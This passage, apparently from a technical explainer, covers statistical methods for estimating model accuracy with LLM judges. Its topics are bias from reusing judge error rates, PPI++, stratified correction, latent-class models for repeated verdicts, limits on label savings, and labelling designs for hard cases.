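The correction is attractive partly because a team could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested such reuse on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the models' reasoning without the final choice or a reference answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

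A third of the questions served as the gold set. On the rest, Fiedler compared several estimates of the accuracy gap with the true gap. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True gap | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with each model's own error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
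| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

Reusing Qwen's error rates made the estimate worse than no correction in all four cases. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The correction therefore put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% when it was 77%. The error formula above, which Fiedler derives for this situation, accounts for about 46 points of the 52-point error. The 95% interval for the gap between the two models ran from −49 to −19 points, so the result would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was better.

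Using separate error rates removed most of this bias, but the interval for the same comparison ran from −64 to +53 points. Mistral Large marked Gemma 3's correct biology answers as correct only slightly more often than its wrong ones (J was 0.09), so the correction magnified chance errors.

PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with many automatic ones. It takes the share of correct answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on unlabelled and labelled answers. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is poor, and for Gemma 3 in biology it got very little. The estimates of +13 and +14 points therefore probably reflect an unlucky split, in which Gemma 3 did better on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest.

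The two models answered the same questions, so this failure occurred without harder questions. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss many more errors when a stronger model writes the answers.

Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before reusing error rates. A clear difference is a warning, but similar values don't show that reuse is safe. In engineering, Mistral Large had a specificity of 64% and a sensitivity of 71% on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 80% and 65% on Qwen's. These differences partly cancelled, so the difference in J could have been due to chance. Reusing Qwen's rates still gave a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

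### Correcting each group of cases separately

If a judge's error rates differ between easy and hard cases, researchers can correct each group separately and combine the results. Suppose half the target cases are easy and half are hard, with the judge's error rates as in the first example. A model gets 80% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones right, or 55% overall. The judge accepts 78% of the model's answers on easy cases and 50.5% on hard ones. Correcting all the cases with the error rates for easy ones gives an estimate of 63.8%, while correcting each group with its own rates gives 80% and 30%, which average to the true 55%.

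Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, developed a method of this kind for estimating how often a model fails. They divide the cases into equal groups by the judge's confidence. In each group, they estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small number of human labels and many more judge verdicts. They also restrict the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible, which reduces chance error but adds a small bias.

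In a test on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, the method was used to estimate how often an older model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe answers. With few labels, its mean squared error was more than 30% lower than the best competing method's. If the error is mostly due to chance, that is like having about 1.4 times as many labels. Without the groups, the improvement was around 9%.

Confidence is an imperfect guide to difficulty, because a judge can be confidently wrong about a misleading answer, which would then be grouped with the apparently easy cases. The estimate can still be about right, because people label a sample from every group, including the one where the judge is most confident. Labelling only the uncertain cases would miss such mistakes.

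### Estimating error rates from repeated verdicts

Some researchers try to avoid gold labels by asking a judge for several verdicts on each answer. They analyse the verdicts with a latent-class model, which assumes that the answers form two hidden classes, correct and wrong, and that the judge accepts each class at its own rate. If a judge accepted correct answers nine times in ten and wrong ones one time in ten, most answers would get either about nine acceptances out of ten or about one. The sizes of these two clusters would show the share of correct answers, and their positions would show the judge's error rates.

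The standard model assumes that a judge's repeated verdicts on an answer are independent, given whether the answer is correct. But a judge may accept the same misleading answer ten times out of ten. The model would then probably count the answer as correct and underestimate the judge's errors.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how often this happens. They took 150 items from VerifyBench's standard set and 100 from its hard set. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, ten verdicts carry as much information as

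10 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. On the standard set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.1 and 1.8.

In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and item set, the standard latent-class model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, by a median of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers contained the value calculated from human labels.

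Zhang and Martinez's own model gives each item its own acceptance probability, which allows for the correlation. Its intervals contained the right value in 90% of combinations on the standard set but only 57% on the hard set. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, it still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.19.

Most of the failures on the hard set came from the prompt that withheld the reference answer. Under that prompt, J was zero or negative for all seven judges, so they accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. Stronger judges or other hard cases could give a different result, because the hard sample had only about 24 correct answers and Yan and colleagues had selected the items because LLM judges disagreed about them. When J is zero, a judge's acceptance rate does not depend on the share of correct answers, so no correction can recover that share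 from it.

Labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 27 points to 4 for those seven judges. By design, the labelled items had nearly the same proportion of correct answers as the whole sample, so a random 10% would have helped less. The labels did little to show which individual answers were correct.

Statistics that measure the consistency of a judge's verdicts cannot replace gold labels either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten required points each. The KR-20 coefficient, which measures how consistently the ten verdicts separate better answers from worse ones, was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending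 on how much the answers varied in quality.

### How many labels a judge can save

Labelling a random sample of the target cases avoids relying on error rates measured on easier cases. A judge can then reduce the number of labels needed, but perhaps not by much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (ICLR 2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half the true labels.

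A variance formula in Shen and colleagues' paper helps explain the limit. With unlimited judge verdicts, the share of labels saved is at most the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and 90 of the judge's 100 verdicts are also right. The judge's ten mistakes lower the correlation least if it rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten correct ones. Every accepted answer is then correct, but only half of the 20 rejected answers are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the judge saves at most 44% of the labels.

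More generally, the largest possible saving for a judge whose verdicts are no more accurate than the model's answers is

1 − 1 / (2 × model's accuracy)

This is 38% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 17% for one that is right 60% of the time. It approaches 50% only when the model is almost always right.

The calculation assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and that the aim is to estimate the model's overall accuracy. It compares the accuracy of the judge's verdicts with the accuracy of the model's answers. If checking is easier than solving, a judge that solves no more problems than the model could still give verdicts that are more accurate than the model's answers and save more than half the labels.

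The limit also assumes that the team has to learn the judge's error rates from the labelled target cases. If the team knew those rates exactly, it could correct an unlimited number of verdicts without new labels. Reusing an old gold set is an attempt to do this, and it is most likely to fail when the new cases are harder than the old ones.

A judge that is more accurate than the model may still save few labels on hard cases. In the first example, the judge's verdicts were right on 67.5% of the hard cases, while the model's answers were right on 50%. The squared correlation between the verdicts and the labels is 0.125, so even unlimited verdicts would save only one label in eight.

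### Measuring accuracy on hard cases directly

To find out how accurate an evaluator is on hard cases, someone has to establish the right answers to some of them. The main designs differ in cost and in what happens when nobody can label the hardest cases:

| Design | Main cost | When nobody can label the hardest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of target cases | Many labels go to easy cases | The sample shows how common such cases are, but not the evaluator's accuracy on them |
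| Fixed quota at each level of difficulty | Someone has to sort the cases first | The hardest quota stays empty or fills with easier cases |
| Separate accuracy for each level | Every level needs enough labels | The hardest level has no accuracy figure |
| Expert panel | Several specialists work on each case | The panel disagrees, or agrees on a wrong answer |
| Answers that become known later | Long delays | Some answers never become known |

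A random sample doesn't require a measure of difficulty, but if 10% of the target cases are hard, it takes about 1,000 labels to get 100 hard ones. If each label takes a specialist an hour, the specialist spends about 900 hours on cases that aren't hard.

Sampling with a quota for hard cases takes far fewer labels to reach 100 of them than random sampling does, but it makes the estimate of overall accuracy slightly less precise. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and an evaluator is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest, or 87% overall. With 200 random labels, the standard error is about 2.4 points for overall accuracy and 11 points for accuracy on hard cases. With 100 labels from each group, weighted by the groups' true shares, the standard errors are about 2.7 and 4.9 points.

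Quotas require a way to sort unlabelled cases, such as Zhou and colleagues' measure, which uses a small model's repeated attempts. Misleading cases can look easy on that measure, so the team also needs to label some cases that look easy.

Once the labels exist, reporting accuracy separately for each level takes little extra work, and it lets readers weight the results to match their own mix of cases. Cases that nobody could label should also stay in the report. If 10% of a random sample has no label and the evaluator is right on 90% of the rest, its accuracy on the whole sample must be between 81% and 91%. Replacing those cases with easier ones would hide this uncertainty and produce a single figure of about 90%.

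An expert panel can label cases that ordinary annotators can't. Three experts need three times as many working hours as one, plus time to settle disagreements. The rule for settling disagreements also affects the result, as it did in the review of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts should work independently and without seeing the evaluator's verdict, which could influence their answers. They should also be able to say that a case has no clear answer. Even then, experts with the same training may make the same mistake.

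In some cases, the correct answer becomes known later. A patient's later illness may settle a disputed diagnosis, and a forecast eventually proves right or wrong. The team can save the evaluator's verdicts now and score them when the answers are known. By then, the team may have replaced the evaluator. It could run the new evaluator on the old cases, but a model trained in the meantime may already have seen the answers.

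Settled cases may also differ from unsettled ones. Surgery confirms a diagnosis only for patients whose doctors decided to operate, and mathematicians are more likely to check a proof that interests them. A team should therefore report what share of its original cases has been settled, and how the evaluator's verdicts on those compare with its verdicts on the rest.
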